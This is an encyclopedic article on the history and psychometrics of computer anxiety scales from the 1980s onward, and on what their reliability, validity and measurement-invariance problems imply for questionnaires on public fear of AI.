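# Computer anxiety research and the measurement of public fear of AI

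## What computer anxiety was and how fear is measured

Computer anxiety is unease or fear about using computers. Psychologists, educators and management researchers in the United States began studying it in the early 1980s, when small computers were arriving in offices, schools and homes. They mostly used questionnaires. A person rated statements like "I avoid using computers whenever I can", and the researcher added the ratings into a score. Pollsters and magazines had already been asking the wider public about computers, usually one question at a time. Researchers now use both methods to ask about artificial intelligence, and the results are cited in arguments about how far governments should regulate it.

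*Computer anxiety* (Powell, 2013), a review of 276 articles from the 1990s and 2000s, takes its definition from a 1990 paper by Parasuraman and Igbaria, who described a tendency to be "uneasy, apprehensive, or fearful about current or future use of computers". This definition covers only fear of using computers, so it leaves out someone who is happy at a keyboard but dreads what credit bureaus do with their databases. Psychologists separate trait anxiety, a lasting disposition to be anxious, from state anxiety, which a person feels at a given moment. Computer anxiety doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it can last like a trait but only one kind of object sets it off. According to *Fear of Falling Behind and the Medicalization of Computer Attitudes* (Sanvitale, 2019), many researchers accepted that most of their participants did not have an anxiety disorder by the standards of American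 psychiatry.

### From the 1960s to now

Later researchers treat a 1963 survey as the first on American attitudes to computers. Robert Lee, a social psychologist at IBM, put statements about computers to 3,000 people and published the results in 1970. According to Harrington's master's thesis, *Computer anxiety* (1986), the results showed that people saw the computer from two perspectives, as a beneficial tool and as an "awesome thinking machine", and the two were not exact opposites. Computers were then mainframes owned by institutions, so probably few of Lee's respondents had touched one. Over the next decade researchers surveyed hospital staff and teachers, and federal education officials used attitude questionnaires to judge their computer-assisted teaching programmes.

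"Computerphobia" became a public topic around 1980. In December of that year, according to Discover's *Look Back*, the magazine's writer John Leo described "computerphobes" and "technopeasants" who feared for their privacy and their jobs. The next year Timothy Jay, writing for educators, gave the first scholarly definition of computerphobia: resistance to talking or even thinking about computers, fear or anxiety towards them, and hostile or aggressive thoughts about them. By 1982 the manufacturer Digital Equipment was advertising "long lasting relief" for computer anxiety, and in 1983 the magazine *Personal Computing* ran a cover story on the phobia. *When people feared computers* (LaFrance, 2015) lists the fears in that story as breaking the computer, losing power, looking stupid and lacking control. The story's writer, Charles Rubin, called computerphobia "a natural reaction to something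 unfamiliar" and advised readers to allow themselves to be a little ignorant for a while. The idea that the fear came from novelty is about as old as the research.

Powell dates the start of the academic work to a 1983 article in a training journal, although Jay's definition and a doctoral dissertation on computer anxiety in college students both date from 1981. From 1985 to 1988 the US Department of Education paid for a Computerphobia Reduction Program, which began with university students and later included their teachers. Sanvitale cites a tally of almost 300 articles and dissertations by the end of the decade, while Powell found only four articles in peer-reviewed journals for 1988. Much of the gap is probably due to Powell's search method, which looked for the phrase "computer anxiety" in three databases and counted only journal articles.

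In the 1990s and 2000s the research spread to the internet and to other countries. Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2024) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* that researchers had also made questionnaires about robots by then, including a 14-item scale of negative attitudes from 2006, which another team reworded for AI in 2021. Wang and Wang built a scale for AI anxiety because, according to their paper *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022, first published online in 2019), nobody had yet made one. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes a later shift from single questions about approval towards instruments with several parts, which separate, for example, worries about biased algorithms from worries about misinformation or about machines taking decisions away from people.

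### Anxiety, attitude and risk perception

Anxiety, attitudes and risk perception are different things, but a questionnaire meant to measure one can easily measure another. Anxiety is a feeling. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of something, which a person may hold calmly. Risk perception is a judgement of how likely some harm is and how bad it would be, for oneself or for society.

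| | About computers | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | "I sometimes get nervous just thinking about computers." | "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious." |
| Attitude | "I think computers are fascinating." | "Artificial Intelligence is exciting." |
| Risk perception | "Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number." | "I am worried that AI could lead to a loss of privacy for individuals." |

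Harrington reprinted the first two computer statements from scales of the early 1980s. The third comes from a survey in the magazine Creative Computing (1976), which listed it under the heading "Computer Threat to Society". The AI anxiety statement is from Wang and Wang's scale, as quoted in *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, and the other two AI statements appear in Krägeloh and colleagues. Both attitude statements are favourable, so disagreeing with them indicates an unfavourable attitude.

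One item that Harrington used separates anxiety from attitude: "Even though computers are valuable and necessary, I still have a fear of them." Someone who agrees has a good opinion of computers but is still afraid of them. Conversely, a programmer could be entirely at ease with computers and think that they are making society worse.

Much of the research in the 1980s did not separate these things. The Computerphobia Reduction Program counted people as computerphobic if they met any one of three conditions: anxiety about dealing with computers, negative views of computers or their effect on society, or self-critical thoughts while using them. By that rule, the programmer was computerphobic. The scale that contains the "valuable and necessary" item had a similar fault, because it counted agreement that the government should regulate computers, or that computers make mistakes, as a negative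 answer. Political opinions may have some place in a scale designed to measure attitudes, but Harrington used this one in a study of anxiety.

Sanvitale concludes from items like these that the researchers turned a social dispute into a private ailment. Student protesters had started the dispute in the 1960s, when they used IBM punched cards as a symbol of a standardised society. She argues that the researchers' cure was exposure to computers plus relaxation or cognitive therapy, and that hardly anybody considered whether the machines were badly designed. She does not deny that some people had real clinical fears. The wording of the items supports her claim that the research confused criticism with fear. It is weaker evidence that the research served to discredit critics, because carelessness about definitions would have produced the same items.

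AI questionnaires have the same problem. Krägeloh and colleagues point to an item in one attitude scale, "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence", which seems to express anxiety. Conversely, Wang and Wang's anxiety scale includes "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job", which a person can agree with because they expect it to happen, without feeling afraid. The privacy statement in the table also opens with "I am worried". *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, notes that writers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust as if they meant the same thing.

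Psychologists often hold that an attitude is made up of thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and at least one AI scale deliberately adds all three into a single score. That score is a reasonable measure of how much people like AI in general, but it is of little use for finding out whether the public feels frightened or has weighed the dangers.

### Scales and single questions

A pollster asks a sample of people a question, ideally choosing them at random from the population, and reports what share gave each answer, whereas a scale gives each person a score. The University of Salford's *Computer Anxiety Rating Scale* entry explains how a well-known questionnaire from 1987 is scored. It has 19 items, each rated from 1 to 5, so totals run from 19 to 95. Some items are favourable to computers, and the researcher subtracts those ratings from 6 so that a higher total always means more anxiety.

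Adding up answers to many statements reduces the effect of any one mistake. If a respondent misreads one statement out of 19, the total shifts by a few points at most, whereas a poll result depends on the wording of one question. But a total of 57 has no plain meaning beyond being higher than 40. There is no natural score above which a person counts as "computer anxious", so researchers have to choose one. Scale scores are also weak evidence of how common a fear is when researchers recruit whoever is easy to reach, and just over half of the studies in Powell's review used college students.

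Reliability is the consistency of a score. One check is simply to repeat the questionnaire: someone who scores 60 in March should score about 60 in April if nothing has happened in between. This is test-retest reliability. The other common check, Cronbach's alpha, concerns whether the items go together, so that people who say computers make them nervous also tend to say that they avoid them. In its standardised form

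α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha rises with length. If r is 0.3, five items give an alpha of 0.68 and 21 items give 0.90. Wang and Wang reported 0.964 for their 21 items, and a pilot of the Chinese translation, in *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, gave 0.88. Both figures look excellent. Put through the formula, though, they imply that the average correlation between items was about 0.56 in the original study and only about 0.26 in the pilot.

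Validity is how well a scale measures what it is supposed to measure, and a high alpha cannot establish it. Answers to nineteen statements about the price of computers might be perfectly consistent with one another and have nothing to do with fear. The hardest test is predictive validity, which is how well a scale forecasts behaviour. Harrington had people fill in questionnaires, trained them on the word processor Wordstar, gave them a long passage to type and correct, and then asked whether they meant to use the program again. Scores on a valid anxiety scale should identify in advance many of those who would answer "never".

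A factor is a group of items that each person tends to answer similarly, which researchers take as a sign of one underlying feeling or belief. Wang and Wang's items form four factors, including one about learning to use AI and another about losing jobs to it. A retired engineer who scores high on jobs and low on learning could have the same total as a nervous student who scores low on jobs and high on learning.

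Researchers can compare scores between groups or years only if the scale works the same way in each, a condition called measurement invariance. Gnambs et al. (2025) tested a nine-item scale of attitudes to AI on 1,083 people in Germany and found invariance across sex, age, education and employment status. Invariance is much harder to achieve across decades. On one scale from 1985, agreeing with "If I had the money I'd buy a home computer" counts as a good attitude, but someone who already owns a computer may well disagree.

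None of these checks shows whether a fear was justified. Harrington, following an earlier writer, called anxiety normal when it is in proportion to the actual danger and neurotic when it is out of proportion, but a questionnaire measures only the anxiety. The danger has to be judged separately, from what computers went on to do to jobs, privacy and so on. This leaves open whether the old measures captured a response to real risk or mostly to the strangeness of a new machine, and whether the scales and polls on AI are any better at telling the two apart.

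## Studies that built the computer anxiety scales

In 1983 Matthew Maurer, a master's student at Iowa State University, wrote a questionnaire to identify people who were afraid of using computers. He and Michael Simonson published it in 1984 as the Computer Anxiety Index. They followed most of the steps a measurement textbook recommends. They first defined computer anxiety, then tried out their statements, checked the scores for consistency, and compared them with how people felt and behaved at a real computer. The Index is therefore a fair example for judging the strengths and limits of careful scales from this period.

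### The Computer Anxiety Index

As quoted by Sanvitale, Maurer and Simonson defined computer anxiety as "the fear or apprehension felt by individuals when they used computers", or when they considered using them. The second half matters because many people in 1984 had never used a computer but could still dread having to.

The statements came from college students. The finished Index has 26 of them, each rated from 1 to 6, and the people who filled it in did not see the word "anxiety". Broek (1987), who gave it to high school students in Iowa, explains that the printed form was titled "Computer Opinions Survey" to avoid biasing the answers. The title was also fairly accurate. For example, the statement "I look forward to a time when computers are more widely used" expresses an opinion about society more than fear.

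Maurer and Simonson piloted the questionnaire twice and reported Cronbach's alphas of 0.94 and 0.96. With 26 items, those alphas correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.38 and 0.48, so the high alphas were not simply a result of the questionnaire's length.

They also gave the Index twice to 25 students, three weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90. With so few students that figure is loose. The usual way to put a margin of error on a correlation is to convert it with

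z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which gives 1.47 here, then to add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), which is 0.42, and convert back. The interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.96. Broek's retests covered a whole semester, and they gave 0.84 for 19 students in a class on application software, 0.82 for 25 in a programming class and 0.73 for 47 who took neither. Students mostly kept their place in the ranking for months, so the Index measures something fairly lasting, closer to a trait than to a passing mood.

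To test whether the lasting characteristic measured by the Index was anxiety, the developers gave people the Index two weeks before a computer class. Once seated at their terminals, the same people filled in the state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire on how anxious someone feels at that moment. Observers also rated how anxiously they behaved. The Index correlated at 0.32 with the state anxiety scores and at 0.36 with the observers' ratings.

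Both correlations were statistically significant, which means only that they were unlikely to be zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which was 10 percent for felt anxiety and 13 percent for behaviour. If the class were divided at the middle on both the Index and the observers' ratings, a correlation of 0.36 would put about 62 percent of people in the same half both times, compared with 50 percent by chance.

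Several things could partly explain the low figures. Two weeks had passed, how someone feels on a given morning depends on many things besides the computer, and observers make mistakes. Error in the ratings lowers a correlation, and a standard correction can estimate by how much. If the observers' ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, which is poor, the corrected correlation would be about 0.53, or 28 percent of the variation. That would be respectable, but most of the variation in how nervous people looked at the terminal would still be unrelated to their scores.

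Maurer and Simonson's published norm table covers 614 people, who averaged 2.23 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 is neutral. As a total over 26 items, the average is 58 and the neutral point is 91. Broek's students had similar averages at the start of the semester, about 60 and 62 in the two computer classes and 70 among those who took neither. If the norm group's scores were bell-shaped and spread about as widely as those of Broek's students, something like one person in 25 would have scored on the anxious side of neutral. That is a rough estimate, but no plausible spread would put most of a group averaging 58 on the anxious side.

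*Evaluation of a videotape designed to reduce computer anxiety in preservice teachers* (Lamb, 1984) quotes Maurer's view that a small but significant number of people were very computer anxious. *Computer anxiety in management* (Howard and Smith, 1986) likewise found the problem among managers less extensive and less severe than the business press had claimed.

Simonson and colleagues continued to develop the Index in *Development of a standardized test of computer literacy and computer anxiety index* (1987). They collected norms from 1,943 students, found a reliability of about 0.90, and revised the items after specialists in instructional computing from around the country had judged them. The specialists were an obvious choice for questions about teaching, but they had chosen to work with computers, so they may not have been the best judges of which worries about computers are reasonable.

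### The fears left out

Maurer and Simonson had already made one such decision. They regarded some fears of computers, including the fear of losing one's job, as "rational" and left them out of the Index, which was meant to measure only irrational fears.

A typist in 1984 who enjoyed her word processor but expected it to put her out of work would not count as anxious under Maurer and Simonson's definition, so a low score would be correct for her. Even if computers had put half a town out of work, the town's average score need not have changed. The Index therefore can't be used to argue that the public was right or wrong about the risks of computers, because its developers excluded those risks from the start.

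The exclusion was incomplete, though. The typist would probably disagree that she looks forward to computers being more widely used, and her disagreement would raise her score. The score could therefore include rational fear without distinguishing it from irrational fear.

There are good arguments for the developers' choice. According to Broek, the manual for the Index describes it as a tool that teachers could use at the start of a course to find anxious students and at the end to see what had changed. A teacher can help a student who is afraid of the keyboard but can't do much about the labour market, so she would have learned less about her class from a total that mixed the two fears. The previous section criticised other scales for this kind of mixing. Scales for opinions about computers in society also existed already. Wagman's (1983) Cybernetics Attitude Scale had 100 items, ten for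 each of ten sectors of society, setting out the case for and against computers in each. A researcher could have given people both questionnaires to distinguish those who were nervous about using computers from those who were calm but critical of them.

Sanvitale is more critical of this research. She begins with the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The Act paid for science and mathematics teaching, standardised tests of attitudes and skills, and more technology in schools, so in her account the measurement of attitudes and the promotion of technology were connected from the start. She also discusses Robert Lee's survey at IBM, whose first two favourable statements were that computers speed up scientific progress and that they are important to "our man-in-space program". Lee also reported that unfavourable attitudes were associated with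 the political beliefs that government owes everyone a comfortable life and that business needs more government control. Sanvitale finds an anti-communist undertone in this.

In 1970 a federal commission wrote to the President and Congress about the "fears" of depersonalisation and conformity behind the student punched-card protests. Sanvitale thinks the commission misread the protesters, because they objected to a particular use of technology and some people in the same movement were enthusiastic about having their own computers. Timothy Jay's 1981 article on computerphobia quoted the protesters' slogan about folding and mutilating cards as an example of aggressive feelings towards computers. By the mid-1980s, Sanvitale argues, the country's fear of falling behind the Soviet Union had become a personal failing. Articles on computer anxiety warned that sufferers would lose job opportunities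 or productivity.

She calls this medicalisation, a term she takes from the social psychologist Martin Bauer. He meant the spread of medical expertise into parts of life that had lain outside it, with the effect of controlling people who deviate. Her best evidence is the wording of the items. Annalyse Raub's 1981 scale includes "In the future, power will be concentrated in the hands of the technology elite". Other scales include "Computers are dehumanizing to society" and "Computers seem 'anti-human' to me". Agreeing with any of these counted against the respondent. The favourable items tended to be vague claims about life becoming easier and faster.

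Her argument fits the Index less well. Maurer and Simonson called the fear of unemployment rational and declined to measure it, which is nearly the opposite of treating criticism as an illness. But leaving it out had a side effect that supports her, because if a field measures only unreasonable fears, readers of its results could easily conclude that there are no others.

The form of the scales also has a simpler explanation. Psychologists already had questionnaires for anxiety about mathematics and exams, and computers were the next subject. Glass and Knight (1988), in *Cognitive Factors in Computer Anxiety*, took their model directly from research on test anxiety, and Sanvitale herself notes that some researchers adapted existing anxiety scales. The Cold War may explain why there was money for computers in schools, but it isn't needed to explain why a clinical psychologist wrote an anxiety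 scale. The timing doesn't settle the question, because publications on computerphobia peaked in 1985 and 1986, soon after President Reagan's missile defence programme began but also while personal computers were spreading.

Her complaint that researchers overlooked bad design is harder to answer. She adds that computer engineers took little notice of the research. One of the most popular scales contains an item that supports her complaint.

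### The other scales

Robert Heinssen, Carol Glass and Luanne Knight published the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale in 1987. Their definition of computer anxiety was broader than Maurer and Simonson's because it also covered hostility towards the machine and the worry of breaking it or looking foolish. The original scale has 19 items and a maximum score of 95 (the University of Salford entry gives 99, a misprint). Glass and Knight used a 20-item version, with scores from 20 to 100. *An Examination Of The Factor Structure Of The Computer Anxiety Rating Scale*, by Havelka and Beasley, also used the 20-item version, somewhat modified, with 331 business students. A score of 45 therefore means something slightly different on the 19-item and 20-item versions.

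Only six of the 20 items in Havelka and Beasley's version mention fear, apprehension, insecurity or intimidation. The others are mostly about confidence and interest, such as "I am confident I can learn computer skills" or "I feel computers are necessary tools in both educational and work settings". Havelka and Beasley say that some items may not measure anxiety, since a person can be bored by computers without being afraid of them. More than 90 percent of their students scored below the neutral point of 60.

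The item with the highest average, 2.86 out of 5, was about being scared of pressing the wrong key and destroying a large amount of information. This is the item that supports Sanvitale. Where software had no way to undo a mistake and did not ask for confirmation, the fear was sensible, and the way to address it was to improve the software. The scale's total score combines this fear with the belief that one must be a genius to use a computer.

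Brenda Loyd and Clarice Gressard's Computer Attitude Scale (1984) dealt better with the mixture of anxiety and other attitudes by scoring them separately. It has ten statements each on anxiety, liking and confidence. Many researchers used the ten anxiety items alone, and Havelka and Beasley list them among the three most popular measures of computer anxiety. Sanvitale mentions that Loyd and Gressard had "judges" review their statements without explaining who the judges were. Other researchers also found less support for treating the three attitudes as separate. A 1990 study of 375 students, summarised by Powell, found factors for liking, confidence and achievement but none for anxiety.

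George Marcoulides took another approach in 1989. On his 20-item Computer Anxiety Scale, students report how anxious they feel in situations that involve computers. He tested it on 225 college students and judged it reliable. The format avoids much of the trouble described so far, because nobody can score high by disapproving of computers. But the results depend heavily on the choice of situations, which included using a typewriter, looking at a high-speed printer and watching someone at a terminal.

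Larry Rosen, Deborah Sears and Michelle Weil, who ran the Computerphobia Reduction Program, went furthest in dividing computerphobia into parts. From five studies of more than 450 university students, they developed separate questionnaires for computer anxiety, attitudes toward computers, and thoughts and feelings about computers. The three measures were nearly independent. Older students, for instance, were more anxious than younger ones but no more negative in their attitudes. Computerphobia was related to mathematics anxiety and general anxiety but distinct from both.

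This result undermines the Program's definition, which counted a person as computerphobic if any one of the three scores was bad enough. When measures are nearly independent, such a rule includes many people. If each questionnaire flagged one student in five and the three were fully independent, the rule would label 49 percent of students computerphobic, though only about one student in 125 would have all three problems.

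| Scale | What people rated | Something other than unease about use |
|---|---|---|
| Raub (1981) | Agreement with statements | Power in the hands of a technology elite |
| Computer Anxiety Index (1984) | Agreement with 26 statements | Hoping for wider use of computers |
| Loyd and Gressard (1984) | Agreement with 30 statements in three sets | Liking and confidence, scored separately |
| Computer Anxiety Rating Scale (1987) | Agreement with 19 or 20 statements | Computers as necessary tools |
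| Rosen, Sears and Weil (1987) | Three separate questionnaires | Attitudes, scored separately |
| Marcoulides (1989) | Anxiety in 20 situations | Using a typewriter |

### Agreement between the scales, and with behaviour

Researchers disagreed about which of these scales measured anxiety. According to Powell's table, Magid Igbaria's 1990 studies of part-time business students used Raub's questionnaire to measure computer anxiety, but Glass and Knight had listed it as a measure of attitude. Havelka and Beasley quote a later assessment of the scales as a group, which called them "generally reliable, but not compatible".

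That verdict is a little harsh on some pairs of scales. In Broek's three groups of students, the Computer Anxiety Index correlated with Loyd and Gressard's confidence items at between −0.62 and −0.77, so students who scored as anxious on one usually scored as unconfident on the other. The two measures shared about 38 to 60 percent of their variation, several times what the Index shared with state anxiety or with observed behaviour. But both are questionnaires that students filled in at about the same time, and they partly cover the same thing, so consistent answers are not surprising. The correlation is good evidence that the two scales overlap but weaker evidence that either measures fear.

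Glass and Knight gave the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale to 135 undergraduates and randomly picked 59 students from the top and bottom thirds of scores. About four weeks after filling in the questionnaires, each student worked through three increasingly difficult learning tasks on an Apple II. Partway through the first task, the program produced a false error message and a loud beep. The students rated their anxiety from 0 to 100 several times and ticked off which of 40 thoughts they had had, such as "It's fun to figure the computer out" and "I'm hungry".

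The scale predicted how people said they felt well. Shortly after logging on, the high scorers rated their anxiety at 41 on average and the low scorers at 20. After the beep, the averages were 51 and 22. The high scorers also reported more bodily signs of anxiety, such as sweating hands, and many more negative thoughts about themselves or the task. The two groups differed less in performance. The high scorers took about 18 minutes to finish and the low scorers 12, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The high scorers made twice as many errors on average, but the number varied so much from person to person that the gap could easily have been chance. They also had less experience with computers and lower scores on college entrance tests, either of which might slow someone down even without anxiety.

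Two details of the design make even these results look stronger than they are. Leaving out the middle third exaggerates differences by comparing only the ends of the range. And the "high computer-anxious" group was not especially anxious. Its average on the rating scale was 57.4, below the neutral point of 60. On Loyd and Gressard's anxiety items, where totals run from 10 to 40 and higher means calmer, it averaged 25.9, almost exactly in the middle. Both scales suggest that these students had mixed feelings about computers, and the study compared them with students who had no worries at all.

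Other attempts at prediction had mixed results. In 1990 Harrington and two colleagues published a training experiment in which 74 students completed Maurer's questionnaire. According to Powell's summary, students who scored higher beforehand asked more questions during the training and were less inclined to use the program in future. The scores therefore predicted behaviour during the training, but only an intention about later use. In the same year other researchers ran a factor analysis on several of the anxiety and attitude scales together. They concluded that computer anxiety and attitudes towards computers were separate, and found some evidence that the anxiety scales measured the same thing. But neither the anxiety scores nor the attitude scores predicted much.

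People's stated interest in treatment was a poor guide to whether they would seek it. In a survey by Glass, Knight and Heinssen, half of the undergraduates said they would be interested in a workshop to reduce computer anxiety. But Rosen reported that students "did not flock in droves" when the Computerphobia Reduction Program offered help on a campus.

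## Studies that retested the scales as computers changed

In one item of the 1987 Computer Anxiety Rating Scale, people rated how sure they were that, with practice, they would be as comfortable with computers as with typewriters. Twenty years later many students had never used a typewriter, yet according to Powell, researchers used this scale more than twice as often as any other measure of computer anxiety between 2005 and 2009. By then several researchers had retested it and other computer anxiety scales.

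### What the retests found

Chu and Spires retested the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale on MBA students in 1991 and found that four of its items performed poorly. The scale was only four years old, so those items were probably weak from the start rather than outdated. The students' answers formed five factors. About twelve years later, Havelka and Beasley found factors that closely matched four of these among their business students. Three of their 20 items did not clearly belong to any factor. One was the item about having to be a genius, whose wording about "special commands" suits a computer operated by typing better than one with menus and icons.

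Havelka and Beasley concluded that the scale's structure had held up fairly well but that its content was out of date. Chu and Spires's version had items on computer printouts and programming languages but none on privacy or the security of online purchases, which Havelka and Beasley thought were likely worries for anyone using the internet.

The factors in Marcoulides's scale changed more. Dyck, Gee and Smither (1998), in *The changing construct of computer anxiety for younger and older adults*, gave the scale to both age groups and did not find his two factors, general computer anxiety and equipment anxiety. The items instead grouped into direct and indirect involvement with computers, which seems to be roughly the difference between using a computer and being around one. The grouping was similar for both age groups, apart from two items.

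Dyck and her colleagues suggested that computer anxiety itself may have changed along with the machines, but Havelka and Beasley held that the fear should stay the same over time and that only the questions need updating. A changed factor structure can't show which view is right, because each retest also used different people. Rosen and Weil found in the 1990s that the same items produced different factors among students in different countries. The new factors of 1998 could therefore come from the nine years that had passed, the particular people who took part, or both.

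Researchers used some of the old scales much less in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Raub's fell from 17 of the articles that Powell reviewed to one, and Loyd and Gressard's fell from 18 to six, even though the total number of articles rose from 128 to 147. Powell's explanation for the decline of Raub's scale was that researchers had modified its items less than those of other scales, and some had become outdated. But the most used scales in both decades all dated from the 1980s, and she called for researchers to keep revalidating them.

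### Testing whether scores are still comparable

Finding similar factors on two occasions does not make the scores comparable. For that, researchers test measurement invariance. They start by assuming that each person's rating of an item depends on the underlying fear in a simple way:

rating = a + b × fear + error

An item's loading, b, is how much its rating rises when fear rises by one unit. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, defines the intercept, a, as the rating expected from someone with an average level of whatever the factor represents. Each item has its own a and b. Comparing 1987 with 2003 would take three steps.

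1. Configural invariance: the researcher checks that the same items form the same factors in both years, and lets every a and b differ. If this fails, the scores are not comparable at all. The regrouping that Dyck and colleagues found suggests that Marcoulides's scale might have failed here.
2. Metric invariance: the researcher forces each item's b to be the same in both years and checks whether the model still fits the answers. If it does, a unit of fear has the same meaning in both years. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which applied the method to a European survey, researchers may then compare how the score relates to other things, such as age.
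3. Scalar invariance: the researcher forces each item's a to be equal as well. If the model still fits, two equally fearful people would be expected to give the same ratings whichever year they answered in, and the researcher can compare averages.

Researchers decide at each step by checking how much worse the model fits after the new restriction. Common rules allow two fit indices, the CFI and the RMSEA, to fall by up to 0.010 and rise by up to 0.015, respectively. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* gives these limits but adds that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs.

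A scale that fails the last step may still be usable. The researcher can estimate a separate intercept for each year for the items that shifted and use the remaining items as anchors, an approach called partial invariance. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites advice that two stable items per factor are enough, and a simulation in which comparisons stayed unbiased even when 80 percent of the items had shifted.

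Comparing scores across years depends on knowing which items still measured fear in the same way. Suppose that admitting to a fear of computers became embarrassing between 1987 and 2003, and that people lowered all their ratings by half a point. If all the loadings were similar, a test for changes in the items would not detect this, and the researcher would report that fear had fallen. Researchers therefore have to argue, on grounds outside the data, that at least a few items kept their meaning.

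Researchers still often don't test whether a scale measures the same thing over time. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed studies that followed the same people over time using one popular statistical model. Of the variables that could be tested for invariance over time, only 35.8 percent were, and only 16.4 percent had evidence of scalar invariance, which is needed to compare averages. Tests between groups are easier to arrange because everyone answers at about the same time. Bandalos and Benson (1990) tested Loyd and Gressard's scale this way, comparing men with women and undergraduates with graduates. *Preliminary validation and gender invariance of the technology anxiety scale* (Checa-Esquiva, Aires-González and colleagues, 2023) compared older Spanish men and women.

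### Four drifting items

A scale that has not been retested can show a drop in anxiety when fear has not changed. Suppose a researcher gives the 20-item version of the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale to students in 1987 and to similar students in 2003, and the two groups are equally afraid of computers. Agreeing with the item that calls computers necessary tools lowers the anxiety score, and more students agree in 2003 because computers have become necessary. If the average scores on this item and three others each fell by one point for this kind of reason, the average total score would be four points lower in 2003.

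The average total falls by 4 × 1 = 4 points. Glass and Knight give a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 11.6 for a sample from the 1980s, so the average falls by about a third of a standard deviation with no change in fear. The drift has a larger effect on the share of people above some cut-off. The 1980s average was 46.8, so if scores were bell-shaped, about 13 percent of students would have been on the anxious side of the neutral point of 60. After the drift only about 7 percent would be, and a newspaper could report that computer anxiety had almost halved.

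An invariance test would detect this in a large enough sample. The example passes the configural and metric steps but fails the scalar step, because four items have intercepts that are a point lower. Once the researcher gives those four items separate intercepts, the other sixteen show no change.

Real totals differ by amounts of this size. Havelka and Beasley's students averaged 42.1, 4.7 points below the 1980s figure, and drift in five items could account for the whole difference. Havelka and Beasley compared their average with 43.6 for an earlier psychology class and concluded that anxiety among undergraduates had been "rather stable over time". Chu and Spires's MBA students, tested in between, had the lowest average, 35.8. Because the differences between kinds of student are at least as large as any trend, and the researchers did not all use the same version of the scale, these averages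 can't show whether computer anxiety fell or stayed the same.

### Items that aged and items that lasted

Items that named a device went out of date fastest. The high-speed printer and computer terminal in Marcoulides's items soon meant little to most users. Updating such an item can also change the comparison it makes. Havelka and Beasley's version replaced the typewriter, a familiar machine that was not a computer, with "basic word processing software". Word processing is a use of computers, so the new item compares one kind of computing with another.

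Items about skills became outdated as people stopped needing those skills. Doubting that one could learn "a new computer language" was a reasonable sign of unease when many courses taught programming, but later many people who used computers all day had the same doubt.

Items about habits and settings became outdated because they came to be true of nearly everyone. In *Assessing Predictive Factors of Attitudes Toward Peer-Supported Mental Health Interventions*, a study of mental health support in virtual worlds, researchers removed three items from an older computer attitude questionnaire for this reason, including "I use email every day". An item that everybody agrees with adds the same number to every total, so it no longer helps to tell people apart.

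Items that simply stated a feeling, such as "I feel apprehensive about using computers", lasted best. Their wording needs no updating, but "computers" meant a terminal in a college laboratory to one generation and a laptop used for banking to another. Someone could be equally apprehensive about both for different reasons.

More surprisingly, two items about power and control also lasted. One is "I dislike working with machines that are smarter than I am". The other describes a fear of becoming dependent on computers and losing "some of my reasoning skills". These were odd things to say in 1987 about a machine used to type essays, but they would fit easily into a questionnaire about AI today. Havelka and Beasley thought the two items might reflect a negative attitude rather than anxiety.

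### Shorter scales and replacements

As the scales aged, some researchers used only a few items. In 2003 Venkatesh and colleagues, who were building a general model of why people accept new technology, measured anxiety with four items copied from the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale. All four express fear or hesitation, and the items about confidence, interest and usefulness were dropped. Powell counted seven articles from 2005 to 2009 that cited this version. Lester, Yang and James (2005) proposed a six-item scale in *A Short Computer Anxiety Scale* and tested it on American and English samples.

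Short scales solve much of the mixing problem but tend to be less consistent, because alpha falls as a scale gets shorter. Four items must correlate at 0.5 on average to reach an alpha of 0.80. Alpha also depends on what people have in mind when they answer. In *Use of Cellular-Enabled Glucometer for Diabetes Management in High-Risk Pregnancy*, patients rated four statements such as "Using technology makes me nervous" before and after trying a device that sent in their blood sugar readings. Alpha was 0.65 before and 0.79 after. Perhaps "technology" was too vague until the patients had a particular device in mind.

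Other researchers updated the old wording. *The Digital Divide Among Low-Income Homebound Older Adults* replaced "computer" with "computer/Internet" in every item it used from an older questionnaire. This change is quick to make, but a person who is happy to type letters on a computer and terrified of online fraud has no good way to answer the reworded items.

In *Identifying and mitigating technology-related anxiety* (2017), researchers who tutored older adults called for new scales covering current devices, services and threats. Steelman and Tislar (2019) then published the Tech Anxiety Rating Scale in *Measurement of tech anxiety in older and younger adults*. Its original 26 items measured how often people worried about things such as viruses, privacy and software updates when using a computer, tablet or smartphone. Steelman and Tislar deliberately left out items about confidence and skill.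 They gave the scale to 108 older adults and 150 college students along with six other questionnaires, including the old Computer Anxiety Rating Scale, and then cut it to 18 items.

The new and old scales correlated at 0.50, so they shared only a quarter of their variation. The old scale was more closely related to people's confidence with computers, as its items would suggest. The new one was related to general anxiety, and across the whole sample the old one was not. The new scale may be better at measuring anxiety, or people who worry about everything may score high on any questionnaire about how often they worry.

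Steelman and Tislar took the similar factors in both age groups as a sign that the scale suits both. However, the students' answers formed five factors and the older adults' answers formed four, and 108 people is a small sample for sorting 26 items into factors. Older adults scored higher on the new scale, but without a test of scalar invariance, that difference might partly reflect how the two groups interpreted the items.

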